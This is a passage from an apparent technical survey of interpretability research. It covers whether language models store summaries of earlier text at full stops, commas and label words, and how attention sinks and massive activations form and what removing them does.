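McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden state of a full stop alone. They trained small transformers to do this for seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, at five depths in each. These transformers reconstructed simple sentences perfectly every time. Word-for-word reconstruction was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more varied grammar.

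The full stop therefore passes the decoding test, but the scores were perfect even at the first layer. After one round of attention, a full stop contains some mixture of the words before it, and a trained decoder can evidently recover the words from a short mixture. So the perfect scores fall well short of showing that the model builds a summary there. McCoy and colleagues also note that this experiment does not show whether the models use the information.

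In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the preceding text from the vectors of single tokens in random Wikipedia fragments. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction was easiest from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and hardest from nouns. Since "the" rarely ends a clause, clause boundaries cannot fully explain this result. A noun's vector may have to hold more information about the noun itself, which leaves less room for context, but the experiment did not test this.

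### Sentiment at commas and full stops

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses information stored at punctuation tokens. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. Each prompt ended with a phrase like "John feels very", and they measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

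They then replaced some of the story's value vectors with those from a version of the story with the opposite preference. A value vector is the content that a position passes on when another position attends to it. They kept the attention weights fixed because otherwise the model could respond to an altered comma by attending to something else.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in the score gap |
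|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase before the comma only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full one. About half of the influence of "John hates parties," went through the comma, and the other half went from the words by routes that bypassed it. Tigges and colleagues call the commas a partial bottleneck because they matter as much as the phrases they summarise but don't replace them. The attention weights were fixed, so the 37% describes how information normally moves through the model. A model free to shift its attention might lose less.

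The balance changed when they put irrelevant text, such as a sentence about the person's hat, after each statement of preference, which ended in a full stop. They measured this balance by dividing the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases before them, so a ratio of 1 means both matter equally.

| Irrelevant tokens after the phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
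|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. The ratio of the two effects could rise because the full stops contribute more or because the phrases contribute less. Factors other than distance also affect it, since the same calculation for the commas in the first experiment gives 0.97 without any added text, although a few words follow each comma within its sentence. The experiment tested only four distances in one model, too few to show what happens over thousands of tokens.

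The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, then removed the direction representing sentiment from the model's hidden states. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

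They conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's contribution passes through commas, because removing the direction at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 38 points when it was removed everywhere. The share is only about a quarter when measured by the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative", which the two removals reduced by 18% and 71%. Replacing each comma's whole vector with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, barely more than removing only the sentiment direction there. Sentiment therefore seems to be most of what the commas contributed to this task. The model still classified 81% of the reviews correctly with the comma vectors replaced, so the commas are not its only route.

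Words, as well as punctuation marks, can hold summaries of earlier text. When GPT-2 small processes the prompt "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", two attention heads write sentiment to the second "movie". Later heads read the sentiment from that position, and they also read the original adjective and verb.

### Differences between models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in simple logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model to answer true, false or unknown. They set the hidden states of all full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, to test whether the model needed them. They also zeroed the hidden states of all other tokens instead, to test whether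 punctuation alone was enough.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

Even the GPT-2 result is weaker than it sounds. The question mark alone was sufficient in the last five layers, but in prompts like the one above it is also the final token, so any model should end up depending on it. Full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient in any of them.

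At layer 4, accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, so the model could do without the full stops. Yet zeroing the full stops alone made accuracy collapse. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark, and accuracy did fall gradually as more of those tokens were left in. Some of the damage from zeroing the full stops must therefore come from the disturbance itself rather than from lost information.

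Swapping hidden states between two problems gives clearer evidence than setting them to zero. When Chauhan and colleagues swapped only the first full stop's hidden state at layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other problem about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at the surrounding layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. In both models, swapping the sentence's words had much less effect by that layer, as expected if their content had moved to the full stop. Swapping the full stop had little effect on Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window or its training on another model's outputs could explain this, but neither explanation has been tested.

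### Label words in worked examples

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A prompt might contain a review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review for the model to label. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model gathers information from each example at its label word in the early layers, then passes it to the final position in the later ones.

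"Label Words are Anchors" tested whether label words collect information from earlier text, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks (sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion), with one example per class and 1,000 test inputs. The experiment blocked the label words' attention to all earlier text in either the first five layers or the last five, and measured how often the model still gave the same answer. Blocking the first five layers changed the answers considerably, while blocking the last five made almost no difference. Doing the same to randomly chosen non-label words had little effect in either set of layers, so the effect in the early layers was specific to the label words.

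For the second half of the proposal, Wang and colleagues found that the label word receiving the most attention from the final position tended to match the model's answer. This is only a correlation. In a more direct test, they removed the examples and kept only the hidden states of a few tokens. When they kept the label words without formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", the model tended to output common words like "the", apparently because nothing indicated what sort of answer was expected. Keeping the formatting tokens as well gave these results:

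| What remained of the examples | Accuracy, GPT-2 XL | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States of label words and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Text of label words and formatting, without the examples | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| States of random other words and formatting, best of 20 sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |

The gap between the second and third rows shows that the label words' states contain information from the examples, beyond the words "Positive" and "Negative". But in GPT-J, the best set of random words came within about three points of the labels. With those words, the model gave its original answer 71% of the time, compared with 89% for the label words. The information was more concentrated at the labels, but much of it was elsewhere too.

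Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out what a label token stores in three newer models with three to four billion parameters. They used meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels, so the models had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. They found that a label token stores the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it. The class affects the token's key, the vector that determines how strongly other positions attend to it, while the label's identity is in its value vector. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers attend to label tokens whose class matches and copy their labels.

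Two patching experiments separate the roles of keys and values at the label tokens. Gao and Gao swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied only the resulting value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 into the original run. In Qwen3-4B, this reproduced 86% of the effect of the full swap. They then kept the labels fixed and replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, which moved the answer by 2.87 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability, and two nats change the odds about sevenfold). Patching the keys at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift.

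Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the answer by only 0.08 nats. The label token may hold much other detail about its sentence, but only the class reaches the answer in this task. The token therefore serves as a much narrower summary than the nearly complete sentences that McCoy and colleagues could recover from a full stop.

Gao and Gao also tried rules that the models never learned from examples, such as one based on the third letter of a word. When they wrote the correct class into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later layers could use the class once it was in the label tokens, so the models had failed at least partly because it wasn't getting there.

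The two studies disagree somewhat about when labels collect their information. Gao and Gao found about twenty heads that collect it in layers 10 to 23, in the middle of the network, whereas Wang and colleagues saw the damage when they cut labels off from earlier text in the first five layers. The studies used different models and labels, and Wang and colleagues mainly compared the first and last layers. Cutting a label off in the first few layers could also stop it from forming a normal representation for the middle layers to add to.

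### Deleting punctuation, and keeping only punctuation

If punctuation marks hold summaries, removing them from the prompt should lower accuracy. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation from two benchmarks and tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the model must find facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Deleting stopwords (common words such as "the", "and" and "in") lowered accuracy more, by 3.0 to 6.5 points on MMLU and 4.0 to 8.6 on BABILong.

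The larger drop from deleting punctuation in long texts fits the distance effect that Tigges and colleagues found. But deletion changes the text as well as removing places where a model could store a summary. Without full stops, it is harder to tell where one fact ends and the next begins, and deleting stopwords removes grammatical information. The text also looks less like the model's training data.

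To deal with this, Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to delete only the stopwords and punctuation marks that it judged unnecessary to the meaning. Accuracy still fell, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. But for two of the four models, this selective deletion lowered BABILong accuracy more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation did. That is hard to explain if accuracy falls only because the model loses tokens where it can store context. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence than patching, which leaves the text unchanged.

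*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite and discarded most tokens other than separators. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. SepLLM keeps only those of the first few tokens, the most recent ones, and separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks. Chen and colleagues first applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. The prompts included eight worked examples for GSM8K, a maths test, and five for MMLU. Every reduced-cache version in this table also kept the first three tokens.

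| What the cache kept | Share of full cache (maths) | Maths | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Separators and the last 256 tokens | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| The last 256 tokens | 26% | 68.6% | 62.1% |
| The last 380 tokens | 48% | 71.4% | 63.4% |

On the maths test, keeping separators worked better than using the same memory for more recent tokens. It also worked clearly better than keeping one token at fixed intervals, so the advantage doesn't come merely from sampling the whole text. This is good evidence that an ordinary model already stores useful information at separators.

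This result doesn't show that the separators hold everything that mattered in the text between them. The last 256 tokens probably included the question in most cases, so the separators mainly preserved the worked examples, and the model scored 68.6% even without them. The separators also took up about a fifth of the full cache (the difference between 47% and 26%), or more than a quarter of the tokens outside the recent window.

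Chen and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch with the same restriction. Beyond a short window of recent tokens, each position could attend only to separators and the first few tokens, so the model had to compress earlier text into them. With a window of 128 tokens, it predicted the final words of passages about as accurately as a normally trained model (33.2% against 33.3%). With a window of 64, accuracy fell to 29.0%. This shows that a model can learn to use separators as summaries when it can't attend to most other earlier tokens, but only the results obtained without training are evidence about ordinary models.

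### What stays with the individual words

If one position summarised a whole word or phrase, the model should not need separate vectors for the parts. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* with constituent-aware pooling, which merges the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one at a chosen layer. The model then continues with the shorter sequence. They tested models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as naming a word from its definition, using only items that the model had already answered correctly.

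The table shows the percentage of answers lost on the definition task when the pieces of each word were merged, either by averaging them or by keeping only the last one.

| Model | Average, 25% depth | Last piece, 25% depth | Average, 75% depth | Last piece, 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 4.9% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-3B | 8.6% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 16.2% | 88.5% | 31.0% | 62.7% |
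| Llama3-8B | 5.9% | 94.6% | 3.4% | 60.4% |

Keeping only the last piece was worse than averaging in every case, so the earlier pieces still held information needed for the task. Merging whole phrases also caused sharp drops in performance, particularly when the task was to give a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine meanings across many tokens and layers, and that last tokens are unreliable summaries of ordinary language, even if they work for names.

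In a fine-tuned Llama3-3B at 25% depth, accuracy was 69% after merging tokens by word and 39% in a control that merged random groups, which supports the idea that the grouping itself matters. Accuracy was higher when merging removed only the boundaries inside words, which suggests that the model had already combined some information within words.

The figures of about 90% for Gemma and Llama need more explanation. Most common English words are a single token in these models, so keeping only each word's last token should leave much of a definition unchanged. Something besides word meaning may also have been lost. The controls don't settle this, because they average over all four of the experiment's merging methods.

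Aljaafari and colleagues also report that larger models are more fragile. Within the Qwen family, the average loss at 25% depth was 10.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 13.6% for the 3-billion one, but in the Llama family the 3-billion model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict fragility, and differences between families, perhaps including how they split words into tokens, seem to matter at least as much.

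This is consistent with the results for commas, because Tigges and colleagues found that the model used both the comma's summary and the original words, whereas pooling removes the individual words.

In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) offer a way to compare words and punctuation directly. They compressed an entire instruction, such as "Given a country, return its capital", into one vector by summing the hidden states of all its tokens at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights chosen by a small trained network. They then put the vector into a placeholder token at layer 2 of a new run that did not contain the instruction. On the kinds of task used in training, the model answered 85.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither the instruction nor the vector. On new kinds of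 task, it answered 63.0% correctly, compared with 95.0% with the full instruction.

The weights indicate which tokens the compressed vector draws on most. Ardoin and colleagues generated 100 rewordings of the question "What is the industry this company operates in?" In 85% of them, the largest weight went to "industry", "field" or "sector". The final punctuation mark had the largest weight in only 10%, but the question mark had the second largest in 75%.

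These are rewordings of a single question. The weights reflect what was useful to a separate network for compression, which may differ from what the model itself uses. The hidden state at "industry" can also include context from earlier words.

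## Attention sinks and whether they hold any information

In many language models, most attention heads give a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it receives far more attention than its content explains. The sink is often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models add to the start of every input and which has no meaning of its own. Although attention moves information between positions, the first token in a causal model can't collect a summary of the prompt for later tokens to read, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

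The first position can't gather information from later tokens because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Its hidden state therefore depends only on the token there. If that token is always BOS, the state is the same for every prompt and can't be used to distinguish one prompt from another. High attention to a position shows that other positions read from it, but not that it has gathered information.

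### What the first position can hold

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, compared the BOS state across eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Its standard deviation was exactly zero at every layer they measured, while the state at the next position varied.

Probes were also trained to identify the topic of 64 Wikipedia excerpts from four topics, so guessing would score 25%. At the positions in Qwen-2.5-3B that received the most attention, the probes scored 22%. The best scores, around 40%, came from positions in Mistral that received less than 1% of the attention. But the probes were noisy. They scored 34% at Mistral's BOS position, which holds no information about the topic, so the constant state is better evidence than the probe scores.

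Qwen models don't add a BOS token, and their sink is the first token of the text. Ruscio and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-3B on 300 prompts that differed only in that token. In two heads at layer 5, the token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of each head's output. The sink in Qwen therefore passes on information, but only about the first token.

Even that information may be faint in later layers. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's state points in nearly the same direction for every input. And if every prompt opens with the same chat template, the first token is always the same, and so are the states of all the tokens in that shared opening.

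### How a token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. It starts with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Each attention layer therefore applies the same linear transformation to that token's vector whatever the prompt, and in the early layers this turns the vector towards a particular direction.

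One or two early MLP layers then amplify it. For a few coordinates of the hidden state, the MLP's output is roughly

λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is that direction and λ is a very large number. A vector that points along s produces an enormous output, while most other vectors produce almost none. The results are massive activations, coordinates that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 of 32 creates them. The huge values then persist in the residual stream until the MLP in layer 31 adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.

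In each of seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. This suggests that position matters more than the token. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, Ruscio and colleagues found that a strong sink appeared at position 8 when they moved BOS there, and that the first position received less than 5% of the attention when they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different models, and one measured activations while the other measured attention.

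Before each attention layer, these models then normalise every hidden state h to the same length by multiplying it by √d/‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates. As an invented example, suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1 in size. Its length is about 1,002, so normalisation multiplies everything by 0.064. The large coordinate becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06. If two tokens share the large coordinate but have nothing else in common, their states have a cosine similarity of 0.996, so the attention layer receives almost identical inputs for both.

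Each head computes the token's key from this rescaled vector. The vector hardly changes between prompts, so the key hardly does either. A head can therefore learn queries that line up with the key, which lets it reliably attend to the token. Heads whose queries line up better with the keys of ordinary tokens do not develop a sink.

Sinks usually form through massive activations, but they can also form without them. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard version, 46.0% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left 44.7% of heads with a sink. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share of heads with a sink to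 61.0%. All three models predicted about equally well. Sinks also formed in a version with no MLPs, so the early MLP is an efficient amplifier but is not required.

### The no-operation and broadcast hypotheses

An attention head's softmax weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. For example, a head that attends to earlier mentions of a name must put its weight on other tokens when there are none.

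Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 8 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives the sink 2,981 and the others 1 each, so the sink's share is 2,981/3,081, or about 97%. The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output is only about 3% of the average value of the other tokens, and the head is almost silent. If the sink's value vector is as long as the others, the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink. The attention pattern is identical in the two cases. (With 10,000 other tokens, the sink's share would fall to 23%, so a head needs a bigger gap between scores to stay silent in a long text.)

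Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turned these two cases into hypotheses. On the no-operation hypothesis, a head attends to the sink when it has nothing to add. On the broadcast hypothesis, the sink sends a shared message to many positions. They showed that a silent head with a strong sink must have a small value vector there:

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

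Here v_s is the sink's value vector, ε is the share of attention that goes elsewhere, δ is the length of the largest output that counts as silence, and V is the length of the longest value vector. If the sink gets 97% of the attention and δ is 5% of V, the length of v_s can be at most about 8% of V. A broadcasting sink should have a value vector of ordinary length, and the updates it causes should point in almost the same direction at every position and differ only in length.

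They applied this test to vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words and have no causal mask. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and sent out nearly identical updates.

Interventions supported the distinction. For sinks with small value vectors, setting the value to zero changed little, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive. For the broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero did substantial damage. Replacing it with the sink's value from a different image did far less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image.

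In language models, too, a large value vector at the sink rules out the no-operation hypothesis, but the sink carries information about the prompt to later layers only if that vector also changes with the prompt. The value vector of a fixed BOS token can't change with the prompt, so BOS can pass on only a constant.

In language models, the evidence mostly favours the no-operation hypothesis, at least for the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports small sink values in the LLaMA and OLMo models and in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. One head in Llama 2 7B attends to many tokens when the input is computer code, but almost only to the first token when it is a Wikipedia article. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites this head as an example. It also studies a simple task in which the model must respond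 to a trigger and otherwise do nothing, and proves that any softmax model that solves the task must place nearly all of its attention on BOS at some position without a trigger.

However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with small value vectors from a subset with large ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. The survey also lists sinks beyond the first token among the things the no-operation theory does not yet explain.

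### Sinks later in the text

A sink in the middle of a text can attend to all the tokens before it, so the argument from the causal mask doesn't apply to it. Some of these sinks form much as the first-token sink does. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can attend so strongly to themselves in the early layers that they are nearly as isolated as the first token, and they then develop massive activations too. In the heads where such a token attends this strongly to itself, it gathers little from earlier text, even though full stops can also hold summaries of that text.

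Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe another kind of sink, which forms later in the network. They examined 11 model families, including Llama 3.1, CodeLlama and Phi-4, and found these secondary sinks only in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. In DeepSeek-14B, which they studied most closely, a few tokens with little meaning behave normally up to layer 22, where the MLP turns their vectors towards the direction of the BOS state and makes them much longer. These tokens then attract attention for 2 to 22 layers, though less than BOS does. Secondary sinks appear around the depth where the BOS sink is weakest, so they may partly compensate for that weakness.

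Secondary sinks could have gathered information about the text before layer 22, but in their final form they seem to act more as a no-operation than as a summary. Their vectors point in almost the same direction as the BOS state, which holds no information about the prompt, and their value vectors are short.

Wong and colleagues noticed that strongly attended tokens tended to have a cosine similarity with BOS above 0.95, so they identified secondary sinks by searching for tokens above that threshold. The evidence is incomplete, however, because this search misses any sink that points in another direction. A similarity of 0.95 also allows a component perpendicular to BOS of up to 31% of the vector's length. In a vector ten times longer than usual, that component could be three times as long as an ordinary token's whole vector. Normalisation would shrink it before the next attention layer,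 but it could still carry some information. Training a probe on this component would show whether it does.

The purpose of secondary sinks is also unclear. They were weak or absent in small base models and more prominent in versions with extra training on mathematics, such as Qwen2-Math. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks support reasoning, but leave open how they affect the text a model generates.

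*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a more active role for later sinks, called "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it. The head then adds the sink's value to each of those tokens, which gives them a shared tag. The tokens carry the tag into later layers, where other heads can use it to group them.

In a theoretical example, a model has to average the numbers after a separator. Given 5, 9, [SEP], 2, 4, 6, the answer is 4. In the first layer, the 2, the 4 and the 6 all attend to the separator and receive from it a large value in a spare coordinate, which serves as a tag. The 5 and the 9 come before the separator, so they can't attend to it and receive no tag. In the second layer, the last position attends only to the tagged numbers, with equal weight, which gives their average. The separator supplies the tag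 but never holds the numbers or their average. The information about which numbers to include is in the tagged tokens.

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in a real model, Phi-3 Medium. In one head at layer 3, tokens in different stretches of the text attended to two different sinks, and the head's outputs clustered by sink. Similar clusters were still visible at layer 17. This shows that tags could persist, but not that later layers use them.

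One attempt to test this compressed the model with three methods. One method preserves the simple, low-rank patterns in the weights that produce the sinks, and the other two don't. With no worked examples in the prompt, the three compressed models scored about the same on the MMLU exam questions. As the number of examples rose to five, the model that kept its sinks scored higher than the other two. That fits the idea that tags help a model separate one example from the next. But the methods also differ in what else they remove, so the advantage may have another cause. The theorem also shows only that a model can average numbers in this way, not that it has to.

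If this account is right, some later sinks do broadcast information, but it is closer to a signal that a token is in the second part than to a summary of the first part.

### Compression valleys

Massive activations also help to explain why, in the middle layers of many models, the hidden states of a text seem to collapse into very few directions before spreading out again near the final layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern, called a compression valley, appears at the same depth as massive activations and attention sinks in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters.

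They stack the hidden states of all the tokens into a matrix and ask how much of its total squared length lies along its strongest direction. They prove that this share is at least

(c + α)/(c + 1)

where c is the squared length of the BOS state divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others, and α runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the others line up with BOS. Suppose BOS is 100 times as long as each of 100 other tokens. Then c is 10,000/100, or 100, and at least 99% of the total lies along one direction even if α is zero.

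The compression in this example comes entirely from one long vector. The other 100 tokens could point in different directions and keep all their information. A valley in this measure is therefore no evidence that the model has compressed the text's content into the sink, or even that the other tokens hold less information than before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do propose that the middle layers compress information usefully, and they found that probes for classification tasks worked best at 25 to 75% of a model's depth. The theorem is compatible with both the proposal and the finding but doesn't imply either.

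To test whether massive activations cause the valley and the sinks, they removed the MLP's contribution to the BOS state at the layer where the activations arise. In LLaMA3 8B, the valley disappeared and the share of heads with a sink at BOS fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M, the valley disappeared but the sinks remained. Together with the results from the models that Sun and colleagues trained, this suggests that massive activations produce the valley directly, while sinks can form without them.

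### What happens when sinks are removed

Even if the first token holds nothing about the prompt, removing it as a sink can do a lot of damage, as Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found in *Lost in the Middle*. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch to memorise lists of 64 items. They then disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received more than 80% of a head's attention.

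Disrupting attention to the sink made the GPT-2 models worse at recalling a whole list. Recall fell at every position, most of all at the start, whereas disrupting attention to other tokens caused only local damage. When the task was to recall just the last few items, disrupting attention to the sink had no significant effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the damage was much smaller and appeared only near the start of the list.

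This position can't be a bottleneck that holds the entire list, because the causal mask hides the rest of the list from it. The no-operation hypothesis better explains why recall of the entire list depends on it. In the earlier example with 100 other tokens, removing the sink gives each of them 1% of the attention. The head then adds their full average to the hidden state, about 30 times as much as before. Many heads doing this at once could drown out the information that other heads carry. In the interventions on vision transformers, blocking attention to a silent sink also did more harm than deleting its value.

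Another weakness of the experiment is that it disrupted whole attention layers, so some of the damage may come from losing those layers' other functions. A cleaner test would leave the attention weights alone and set only the sink's value to zero. If recall survived, the sink's role would be to keep heads inactive. Interventions that change every position, including BOS, could have similar side effects, because many heads may depend on the BOS state staying as it is.

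Sinks seem to matter less in masked diffusion models, which have no causal mask. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rulli and colleagues in which masking the strongest sinks caused only minor drops in performance. Sinks in these models can attend to the whole text, so they are better placed than a causal model's BOS token to hold a summary, but the small drops suggest that the models don't rely on them for one.

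Part of the reason may be that the sinks keep moving. In LLaDA and Dream, Myrzakhan and colleagues found that the main sink drifts from earlier to later positions as the model generates text, whereas in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 it stays in place. If another token can easily take over as the sink, removing one won't do much harm.

They also compressed LLaDA by deleting half of its weights, and gave less importance to sink tokens when choosing which weights to keep. Giving sinks less importance raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 52.7% to 53.2% with one standard method, and made almost no difference with another. These results show that sinks don't need special protection during compression, but not that the model can do without them.

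### Architectures without sinks

If sinks exist to let heads output almost nothing, a model that can shrink a head's output directly shouldn't need them. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding gates, which are small learned functions that can scale a head's output down towards zero. They also trained models by counting prediction error only at later positions in the text.

| Version of the model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
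|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| One gate per head, set by the current hidden state | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate per token, shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| One gate per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Standard, error counted only from position 1,024 on | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Gates that respond to the current hidden state nearly eliminated sinks, provided each head had its own gate, while gates that stayed the same for every input hardly reduced them. This is good evidence that sinks let a head switch off depending on the context, and that a model can predict just as well without them.

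The last row shows that training data also matters. Sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens when they are active, and Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help these heads ignore distant text. A model that never has to predict from a short context gains less from ignoring distant text. The model in the last row had massive activations ten times larger than the standard model's, which is further evidence that large activations alone don't create sinks.

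Gating may not remove every kind of sink. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, no-operation sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate route for shared information outside the token sequence reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53. Another common remedy is to add registers, which are blank tokens meant to receive attention. In DINOv2-G, registers took over most of the sinks' role. Most of the registers behaved like no-operation sinks, and a few broadcast. Whether gated language models also develop more broadcasting sinks is an open question.

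Another way to avoid sinks is to change the softmax itself. The proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* depends on attention weights having to add up to one. The paper also shows that attention based on ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros, can solve the same task without a sink, and it cites earlier experiments in which sinks disappeared after this change.

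Linear attention replaces the softmax with a calculation that takes less computation for long texts. The same reasoning suggests that its effect on sinks depends on whether the attention weights still have to add up to one. A head still needs somewhere to put its attention if they do, but otherwise it can output zero and shouldn't need a sink. Measurements on trained models would have to confirm this theoretical prediction.

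### Giving the first token something to hold

*BOS Summary: The First Token Matters* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes vision-language models so that the BOS token holds a summary of the input, and reports that this improves their answers. This result does not contradict the view that an ordinary BOS token holds no information about the input, which is also the paper's starting point.

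The method removes the causal mask only for the BOS position, and only in one layer. While the model processes the prompt, BOS can attend to every token in it, including image tokens, so the attention output at BOS is a weighted average over the whole prompt. In the layers above, later tokens in both the prompt and the answer can access this average by attending to BOS. The method needs no training and does not change the model's weights.

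Zhu and colleagues confirmed that, without the change, the BOS state is nearly the same for every input. They then tried to match each changed BOS state to the right input out of 500 by comparing it with the average state of each input's other tokens. At the best layer, this worked for 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

The table shows average scores across four benchmarks for each type of input. The baselines were direct prompting, step-by-step prompting, and two other techniques that alter the sink.

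| Model | Input | Best other method | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | images and text | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | images and text | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | images and text | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | images and text | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | text | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | text | 69.3 | 70.8 |

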